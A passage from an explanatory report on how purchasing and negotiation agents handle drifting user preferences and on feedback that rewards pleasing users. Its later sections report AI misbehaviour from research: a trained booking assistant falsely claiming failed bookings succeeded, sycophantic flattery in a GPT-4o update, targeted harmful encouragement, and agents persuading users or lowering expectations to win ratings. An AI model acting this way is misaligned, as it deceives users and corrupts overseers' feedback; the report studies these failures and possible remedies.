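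The changes in the experiment were also abrupt. The researchers reshuffled the shopping users' preferences at random and inverted the household users' preferences, so that someone who drank herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. Real preferences often shift more gradually. *EvoArena* (2026) includes simulated users whose preferences change in up to five steps, as they have new experiences or their routines and constraints change. When a user's tastes shift a little at a time, the agent may never make a mistake large enough for the user to correct.

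### Overfitting to the last few deals

Corrections can also mislead an agent that gives each one too much weight. PAHF replaces the old text of a note after a single correction, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback. An agent that uses numerical weights can instead adjust them partway toward a correction, but it has to determine how far.

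Suppose Nadia's agent now buys something for her every week. After each deal, it works out a reading, the delivery weight that would best explain her reaction. It then changes its estimate by

G × (reading − estimate)

where G is the gain. In the Gaussian user model described earlier, the gain shrinks towards zero as evidence builds up. If the agent expects her preferences to keep changing, the gain settles at a higher level. When the weight wanders at random with variance q per deal and the readings have a noise variance of r, the best steady gain solves

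G²/(1 − G) = q/r

If q/r is 0.5, the best gain is 0.5. If q/r is 0.05, because her preferences change less or her reactions are noisier, the best gain is 0.2. While her weight stays the same, an estimate with a gain of 0.5 is about as reliable as an average of three readings, and one with a gain of 0.2 is about as reliable as an average of nine. An agent overfits to recent outcomes when its gain is too high for the noise in the feedback.

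In the table, Nadia's delivery weight and the agent's estimate of it both start at 0.6. In one case, she reacts to a single deal as if the weight were 0.2, perhaps because she is about to go on holiday and is in no hurry. In the other, the weight really falls to 0.3. All other readings are free of noise.

| Deal | One-off: reading | Estimate, gain 0.5 | Estimate, gain 0.2 | Real fall: reading | Estimate, gain 0.5 | Estimate, gain 0.2 |
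|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The estimate moves too far after the one-off reading when the gain is higher, and is slow to follow the real change when the gain is lower. Three readings after the fall, it is still too high by about 0.04 with the higher gain and about 0.15 with the lower.

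These errors matter when they change what the agent buys. Suppose it always chooses between the fast deal ($700, in 2 days) and the cheap one ($440, in 9 days). The fast deal is better for Nadia if her delivery weight is above about 0.48. After the one-off, the agent with the higher gain wrongly buys the cheap deal once, which lowers her utility by 0.16. After the real fall, the agent with the lower gain buys the fast deal two more times than the other agent, which lowers her utility by 0.49. In this example, the higher gain is better if she has no more than about three misleading reactions for each real change. No single gain is best for both cases, and the agent doesn't know in advance which one it will face.

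The best gain also depends on how recent the agent's information is. Suppose q is 0.0005 per week and r is 0.01, so the best gain for weekly purchases is 0.2. If Nadia buys nothing for half a year, the agent should become less certain about her weight, and the best gain for her next reaction rises to 0.6. The extra uncertainty also makes asking her a question more valuable, so an agent that tracks its uncertainty will start asking again, even if it only asks when it is unsure.

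### Preferences that depend on the situation

Kate asked for tea because she was sleepy, not because she had changed her mind about Coke, and she may want a Coke again tomorrow. If an agent treats such differences between situations as changes over time, no choice of gain will solve the problem.

Suppose Nadia alternates between orders for her home, where her delivery weight is 0.8, and orders for a holiday flat, where it is 0.2. An agent with a single estimate and a gain of 0.5 settles at an estimate of 0.4 before each home order and 0.6 before each order for the flat, because its last update always came from the other place. It buys slow deals for her home and fast deals for the flat, so every purchase is wrong. With a gain of 0.2, the estimates are 0.47 and 0.53, and every purchase is still wrong. A much lower gain would keep the estimate near 0.5, and the agent would always buy the fast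 deal and be wrong half the time.

Two separate estimates would solve this, but each would be based on only half of the feedback. The agent also has to recognise the situations in which the user's preferences differ. It might never guess that Nadia is more patient about the flat unless she mentions it.

### Preferences that form during the conversation

A user can also seem to change her mind when she has only just formed an opinion. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, describe this process with a model they call CoPref. At any point in a conversation, the user has preferences about only some of a product's features. What the agent has to do to help her form the others depends on the type of feature, and the types come from economics:

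| Type of feature | What the user needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | Price or size |
| Experience | Examples to react to | Whether she likes a detachable hood |
| Credence | An explanation | Viscose or lyocell fabric |

The researchers tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Each person was asked about ten features, and nobody could answer every question without help. People could state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples, and in 75% after asking for an explanation. The same feature could be easy for one person and hard for another, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of difficult features.

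Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark, CoShop, in which an agent talks to a simulated user for up to five turns and then recommends five products. The user picks one based on the preferences she has formed by then. The pick is correct if the real person behind the simulation bought that item or rated it highly. No model got more than 56% right in any of the three product areas (fashion, films and books). Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when the researchers gave it all the preferences in advance, but only 27.6% of the time in conversation with the users.

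The models typically asked many questions and gave no explanations, so the users never formed preferences about the credence features. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's product descriptions in the conversation with complete ones, the share of correct picks rose from 36% to 46%.

*ACCORD* found a similar weakness. In its shopping tasks, agents scored between 0.71 and 0.80 out of 1 on preferences the user hadn't mentioned, but only 0.09 to 0.23 on triggered preferences, which form when the agent brings up a feature. Instructing agents to reason about uncertainty before each step did not consistently help.

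CoPref assumes that a preference never changes once the user has formed it, so CoShop doesn't test preference drift. But an agent in regular use has to distinguish a changed preference from a newly formed one. When Nadia realised that she also wanted her old machine removed, her delivery weight fell, but delivery still counted 7/3 times as much as price. An agent that tracks only the delivery weight will mistake that fall for drift, so it should also track the ratios between the weights of her older priorities.

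### Remembering preferences across sessions

To make any of these distinctions, an agent needs a record of what the user said, when she said it and what it was about. Current memory systems often lose this information or fail to use it.

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 99 sessions with each of four simulated users, spread over a fictional four months. The users had preferences about how the agent should behave, such as how much to explain or when to ask for confirmation. Some preferences differed between work and private life, and five of each user's preferences changed during that time. The table compares agents without memory to agents that kept a text file about the user and read all of it before replying.

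| Measure | No memory | Text file |
|---|---|---|
| Right both before and after a change | 11.2% | 25.4% |
| Right both at work and in private life | 21.8% | 14.4% |

The file helped agents keep up with changes, but the agents applied preferences too widely. One user asked for one task at a time during a private session. The agent recorded this as a general rule, and most of the models then followed it at work too, where the user wanted something else. The agents rarely had trouble following a preference they knew, choosing correctly in more than 98% of cases on both measures when the researchers told them the right one.

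Li and colleagues also tested three systems that store past sessions and retrieve the parts most similar to the current request. Overall, these systems did no better than having no memory. In one case, a system had stored both an unprompted reminder and the user's objection to it, but retrieved only the reminder, and the agent then contacted the user too often. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a related problem, in which one user's food preferences changed and a system of this kind had no way to give outdated records less priority.

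A bargaining agent could fail in the same way. If it searches its records for "washing machine", it may find Nadia's last purchase but miss her complaint two weeks later that she had paid too much for speed.

### Waiting for a second surprise

An agent can avoid both overreacting and reacting too slowly by keeping its gain low most of the time and raising it only when there are signs of a real change. A single surprising reaction is usually weak evidence. Suppose there is a 2% chance before each deal that Nadia's preferences change, and that her reactions always fit her new preferences once they do. If her preferences haven't changed, each reaction still has a 10% chance of misleadingly suggesting that they have. The probability of a real change is then about 17% after one surprise, 70% after two in a row and 96% after three.

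This calculation assumes that misleading reactions are independent. If Nadia is short of money for a month, she may react differently to four deals in a row, and the agent will mistake the effect of a temporary shortage for a lasting change in her preferences.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, use a similar principle for agents that hold long conversations. Their system gives each belief about the user a confidence between 0 and 1 and scores how strongly each new message conflicts with what it has stored. It responds in one of three ways:

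- If there is little conflict, it raises its confidence in the beliefs that the message supports.
- If the message is ambiguous, it stores a provisional belief with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.7. Further support can raise this to 0.8, at which point the belief counts as a fact.
- If there is a clear conflict, it stores the new belief as a fact and lowers its confidence in the old one without deleting it.

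Each supporting message moves a belief's confidence part of the way towards 1, much like the gain. If each message closes 30% of the gap, a provisional belief at 0.6 becomes a fact after two messages.

The researchers tested the system on conversations of 350 turns in which a simulated user gradually reversed an attitude, amid chatter that used the same keywords. After the change, its accuracy recovered to 84%, compared with 78% to 80% for three rival systems and 54% for a fourth. Without provisional beliefs, it reached only 72%. Zhong and colleagues designed this test themselves, but the drop without provisional beliefs is good evidence that waiting helps. The system still acts immediately on a clear contradiction, so one strongly worded remark could override a stable preference.

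Methods like these work only if there is some sign of the change. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that memory systems update when a new message arrives, and so miss changes that nobody mentions. The paper is about data in applications, but a negotiation agent has the same problem when its user starts a new job and doesn't tell it. The agent would cover this case by growing less certain of the user's preferences over time, or by asking about them on a schedule.

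### Short-term and long-term estimates

An agent can also keep two estimates of the same weight, one with a high gain and one with a low gain. In the earlier example, the estimates differ by 0.12 after the one-off and by 0.09 after the first reaction to the real change, so the agent can't yet distinguish the two cases. By the third deal, the gap has closed after the one-off but is still about 0.12 after the real change. A lasting gap therefore suggests that the low-gain estimate is out of date.

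The two estimates can also serve different purposes. If Nadia needs everything quickly in the week before she moves house, the short-term estimate should guide that week's purchases and then expire. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan et al., 2026) makes this distinction when building profiles of simulated social media users. Each explicit action, such as a like, adds 1 to an evidence score, and each implicit one, such as lingering on a post, adds 0.5. A short-term interest, such as one tied to a trip, needs a score of only 3. A long-term preference needs 20 if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit.

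Their data averaged more than 4,000 actions per user over 30 days. Participants in Project Deal made about five deals each, so an agent with similar thresholds would need months of constant trading to accept a single long-term preference. A bargaining agent can't wait for that much evidence, but it can ask the user directly.

### Checking before replacing an old preference

After Nadia's first surprising reaction, the agent could ask, "Is that just for this order, or from now on?" Her answer would show whether the change is a one-off or lasting much sooner than further deals could. Without asking, the agent would keep buying the fast deal, because the chance of a real change is only 17%. If her weight has in fact fallen to 0.3, the fast deal is worth 0.245 less to her than the cheap one. Asking is therefore worth about 0.04 (0.17 × 0.245) for the next purchase alone, and more if the answer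 also guides later ones.

Too many such questions would annoy users. In CoShop, GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already stated clearly. An agent should ask only when its records and the user's latest reaction point to different deals. The question should also be specific, because "Do you still want fast delivery?" leaves open whether Nadia's answer applies to her home, the holiday flat or both.

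Even after a user confirms that a preference has changed, the agent should keep the old one on record, because it may still apply in another situation or the user may have been mistaken. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, trained a language model to write records that allow for this. Each contains a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and its status. A preference can be active, superseded by a newer one, or retracted because the user asked the agent to stop using it. For example, Nadia's record might show that she prefers fast delivery, that she said so in March and has chosen it twice since, that the preference applies to her home, and that it is still active.

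So far, the measured benefit of these extra fields is small. Compared with the same method using plain text, they improved the accuracy of two agents' answers to questions about users by 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points. In tasks such as ordering deliveries, they slightly raised both agents' average scores but lowered the share of tasks that the agents completed on all four attempts, from 17.3% to 13.1% for one and from 13.6% to 12.8% for the other. Lu and colleagues report that their system still has trouble with retracted preferences. A well-organised record lets an agent undo a mistaken update, but the agent still has to interpret the record correctly when it chooses a deal.

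## When feedback rewards pleasing or changing the user

An agent that learns from its user's approval can win that approval by telling her what she wants to hear or by changing what she wants, without getting her a better deal. Both problems have appeared in research, and the first has also appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

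OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

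For example, Nadia might pay $700 for a washing machine and then ask her agent whether that was a good price. The agent could tell her that other buyers paid $620, or it could congratulate her.

| Answer | Primary score | Approval score | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 50% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.70** | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | **0.65** |

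The flattering answer wins once approval has more than 40% of the weight, although neither answer's scores have changed.

OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem more generally to too much attention to short-term feedback.

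### Why the tests missed it

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. Such tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence of quality. Training had rewarded the same kind of approval, so a model that had learned to please people would pass the test because of that fault.

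The other tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive user data, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

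OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let problems such as deception block a launch even when user data looked good. It also planned to put much more emphasis on long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

GPT-4o was a chatbot that did not bargain for anyone. The update also changed one model for all users, whereas a negotiation agent may only be adjusting its estimate of one person's preferences. The claim that negotiation agents would develop the same fault is therefore an inference. It is most plausible for agents whose reward is the user's rating when a deal closes. Those users may find it even harder to judge the result, since people in Project Deal hardly seemed to notice when they got worse deals.

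### Learning to hide a failed booking

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had produced a more extreme version of the problem, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using simulated users' ratings as the reward. They ran repeated rounds of training in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations.

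The setting closest to a purchasing agent was a booking assistant. When it tried to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, the software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, it claimed that the booking had succeeded, carried on as if it had never tried, or discouraged the user from booking, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather. The reward explains why this assistant misled its users, whereas Pan and colleagues could not explain why the agents in PRESENT did so.

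In another setting, users asked for help with problems such as gambling or smoking. When only 2% of them would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from their background information and give them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings and random checks would probably miss this. A negotiation agent with a detailed user model would have similar information about who is easy to please.

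The obvious remedies were only partly effective:

- **Adding safety training.** Even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the counselling setting. They did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.
- **Filtering the conversations.** A second model removed harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

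Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, and they designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The study shows that a model can learn such behaviour when feedback rewards it, but not how often real feedback does. The main model is old and small, though the harmful behaviour also appeared in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### What real users reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta later trained a chatbot using the heart emoji that real users can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of answers receive one, so the researchers first trained a model to predict which answers would. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

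| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

This is better evidence about the effect of approval than OpenAI's account, because nothing else in the training changed. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on expert judgements, not from the users. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason.

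Both heart-trained versions also ended their answers with a follow-up question about half as often. Those questions were often general offers of further help, not questions about preferences. But if rewarding a negotiation agent for approval had the same effect, the agent would ask fewer of the questions it needs to learn what its user wants.

Another study suggests why approval is a poor guide. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and measured how accurate it remained when a user pushed for a wrong answer. It scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. Nearly 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

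However, users did not rate the flattering versions above the ordinary one. The ordinary model already agreed with users 71.7% of the time on one test, so more agreement may have added little. People also had little to gain from accuracy in these tasks, so their ratings may reflect tone more than a dislike of the truth.

When people can compare several systems, many choose the agreeable one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. An agent may therefore have a poor model of a user's preferences even when the user feels understood.

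*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in real conversations. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations that the researchers had flagged as potentially disempowering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces sycophancy to the preferences in the data and finds that training amplifies it even with unlimited data, so more ratings would not remove this bias. The paper also offers a correction to the reward, but its proofs assume idealised training.

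### Which version of the user should the agent serve?

An agent could also improve its ratings by changing Nadia's preferences, which flattery leaves unchanged. Suppose it buys the machine for $440 with delivery in 9 days, which is worth 0.41 to her at her price weight of 0.3. It then persuades her that paying for speed is wasteful, and her price weight rises to 0.7. She now sincerely rates the purchase highly because the same deal is worth 0.69 to her, almost as much as the fast deal was worth before (0.705).

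Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask how to judge an agent when a user's preferences can change. In their example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some, so the assistant can't obey both instructions.

The standard mathematical model of an agent's decisions has a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads to each new situation, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, and let the agent's actions change θ. The agent's total reward is then

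R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(last step)

and the designer has to decide which θ to use at each step. If one plan is best for every θ that the person could come to have, the choice doesn't matter. Otherwise, even complete knowledge of her present and future preferences doesn't determine what the agent should do.

Suppose Nadia's agent has time for one proposal. It can try for the fast deal, which the seller accepts 60% of the time, or take the cheap deal, which is certain, and then persuade Nadia to care more about price. At her original weights, trying for the fast deal is worth 0.503 on average and the cheap deal is worth 0.41. At the new weights, the cheap deal is worth 0.69. Without the agent, she would buy nothing, which is worth 0.2, and her weights would stay the same. The table applies the eight answers that Carroll and colleagues compare.

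| Preferences that count | What Nadia's agent does | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Her original ones | Tries for the fast deal | She can't change her mind, even for good reasons |
| Those she has at the time of each deal | Persuades her, if it will make at least two such purchases | It pays to change her if later ratings make up for the first |
| Those she has at the end | Persuades her | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
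| Her current ones, with no planning ahead | Tries for the fast deal | The agent is less capable, and influence that pays off at once is still rewarded |
| Those she would have had without the agent | Tries for the fast deal | The agent can't help her develop better preferences |
| Those she has at the time, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Tries for the fast deal | Little may be left for the agent to do |
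| The ones a designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone else decides what she should want |
| All versions, each of which must do at least as well as without the agent | May do either | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

A rating at the end of a purchase is closest to the third answer, because Nadia gives it after any persuasion has had its effect. Carroll and colleagues make a similar comparison with the usual way of training language models on human feedback.

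The second answer seems fairer because it counts how she feels at each point, but over a longer period it can reward the system for influencing her. In one of the paper's examples, Bob values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 at first, but after seeing one he values each further one at +100. The second theory offsets the first, and from the third onwards the system gets a net reward for having changed him.

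Using only the user's original preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In another example, Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will make him an unhappy poet and keep him writing.

The last answer is too permissive in Nadia's case, though it is often too cautious. Under either set of weights, both options are better for her than no deal, so the answer doesn't rule out persuading her. How much it protects her depends on how badly off she would be without the agent.

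Asking her again is a good way to detect ordinary preference drift, but it wouldn't solve this problem, because once persuaded she would confirm her new weights. The agent can at least record what it said to her before her weights changed, and score its deals at both the old and new weights. If a deal looks good only at the new weights, someone other than the agent should check how she came to adopt them.

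### Bargaining changes what people like

Preferences can also change during a negotiation without anyone intending it. In *Dynamic Valuation* (Curhan, Neale and Ross, 2004), participants played a student and a financial aid officer negotiating the terms of a student loan face to face. They came to like proposals more after offering them or finally accepting them. This fits dissonance theory, the idea that people adjust their attitudes to match their actions.

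The researchers also expected people to like a proposal less if it came from the other side. This was true of the loan officers but not the students. In some versions of the experiment, participants rated the proposals in advance or talked briefly before bargaining. *Dynamic Valuation* reports that these steps affected how liking changed, how often the pairs agreed, and how satisfied they were afterwards.

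If the same happens when an agent bargains for someone, Nadia might like the cheap deal more after agreeing to it, and an agent that takes her later approval as evidence of her earlier preferences would overestimate how much she cared about price. Just asking her to rate the options might also affect what she later thinks of them. But the participants were playing roles and did their own bargaining, so the effect could be weaker for someone who only sees a summary from her agent.

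Ratings also depend on the user's expectations. *What makes negotiators happy* cites research in which negotiators with lower expectations were more satisfied with their outcomes, and notes that expectations shift during bargaining. An agent could therefore improve its ratings by lowering the user's expectations.

Suppose Nadia rates a deal at its utility plus half the amount by which that utility exceeds what she expected. The cheap deal's utility to her is still 0.41.

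| What she expected | Her rating | Price weight the agent would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.315 | 0.16 |
| 0.3, after the agent warns that sellers are being difficult | 0.465 | 0.38 |

Her actual price weight is 0.3 in both cases, but an agent that ignores expectations misestimates it both times. The warning raises her rating as much as improving the deal by 0.1 would.

Some warnings are honest and useful, since Nadia should know if fast delivery is unlikely. The agent's designers could check whether its warnings are honest by comparing its forecasts with what happens. If it repeatedly forecasts a 30% chance of a fast deal but gets one 70% of the time, it is lowering expectations too far.

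### Rating a deal after its consequences are known

One remedy is to ask for a rating only after the user has seen how the deal turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that gave shopping advice. The chatbot could see the features of three products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer who rates the advice immediately is rating what she expects from the product, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

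The researchers compared two ways of training the chatbot. In the first, a simulated customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. In the second, called hindsight simulation, a language model simulated the purchase and told the customer whether the product met her requirement before she gave her rating. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the customers' decisions fell, and the chatbot learned to claim features that products didn't have. Both satisfaction and the real value of decisions rose when the chatbot was trained with hindsight simulation.

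They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement to meet, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Real value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
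|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings, although people who used the first one would on average have done better to buy nothing. The second ratings reflected this difference. This is strong evidence that hindsight helps against false claims. However, the researchers assigned the requirements, so participants were not judging purchases by their own preferences.

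In hindsight, these buyers learned whether a product was suitable, but not whether a better offer had been available. Like the satisfaction ratings in Project Deal, a late rating could therefore fail to reflect that the price was too high.

Hindsight also doesn't address changed preferences. The method assumes that the customer's preferences stay fixed and only her beliefs about the outcome can be wrong. If the agent has persuaded Nadia to care mostly about price, she will still be happy with the slow delivery when the machine arrives, and having accepted the deal may make her like it more.

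### The price of waiting

Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes because letting real people suffer bad ones is costly and raises ethical problems. Waiting for real outcomes also slows the agent's learning. Suppose Nadia buys something every week and her preferences change, so that each fast deal is now worth 0.245 less to her than a cheap one. If she rates each deal four weeks later, the agent makes the same mistake four more times before the first useful rating arrives. Those four repeats lose her 0.98 in total, nearly the value of a perfect deal.

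Late ratings are also harder to interpret. If the machine breaks down after a year, Nadia may blame the agent for a fault that nobody could have predicted. Han and colleagues report that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep returning, can be much harder to predict than immediate reactions. OpenAI's plan to rely more on long-term satisfaction is sensible, but these problems make it difficult.

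Simulation avoids the wait, and the agent has no incentive to mislead the customer about an outcome it can't influence. But the simulation can be wrong. If it assumes sellers always deliver on time, the agent will learn to trust delivery promises that a real buyer would find to be false. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of consequences.

An agent's designers could collect late ratings for only a random sample of deals and compare them with the immediate ratings for the same deals to see whether satisfaction drops. In the 200-person study, the average rating dropped by 1.09 points for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. If ratings vary as much as they did in that study, about two dozen pairs of ratings would usually be enough to detect a drop of that size. The agent could keep learning from immediate ratings as long as the late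 ratings stayed close to them.
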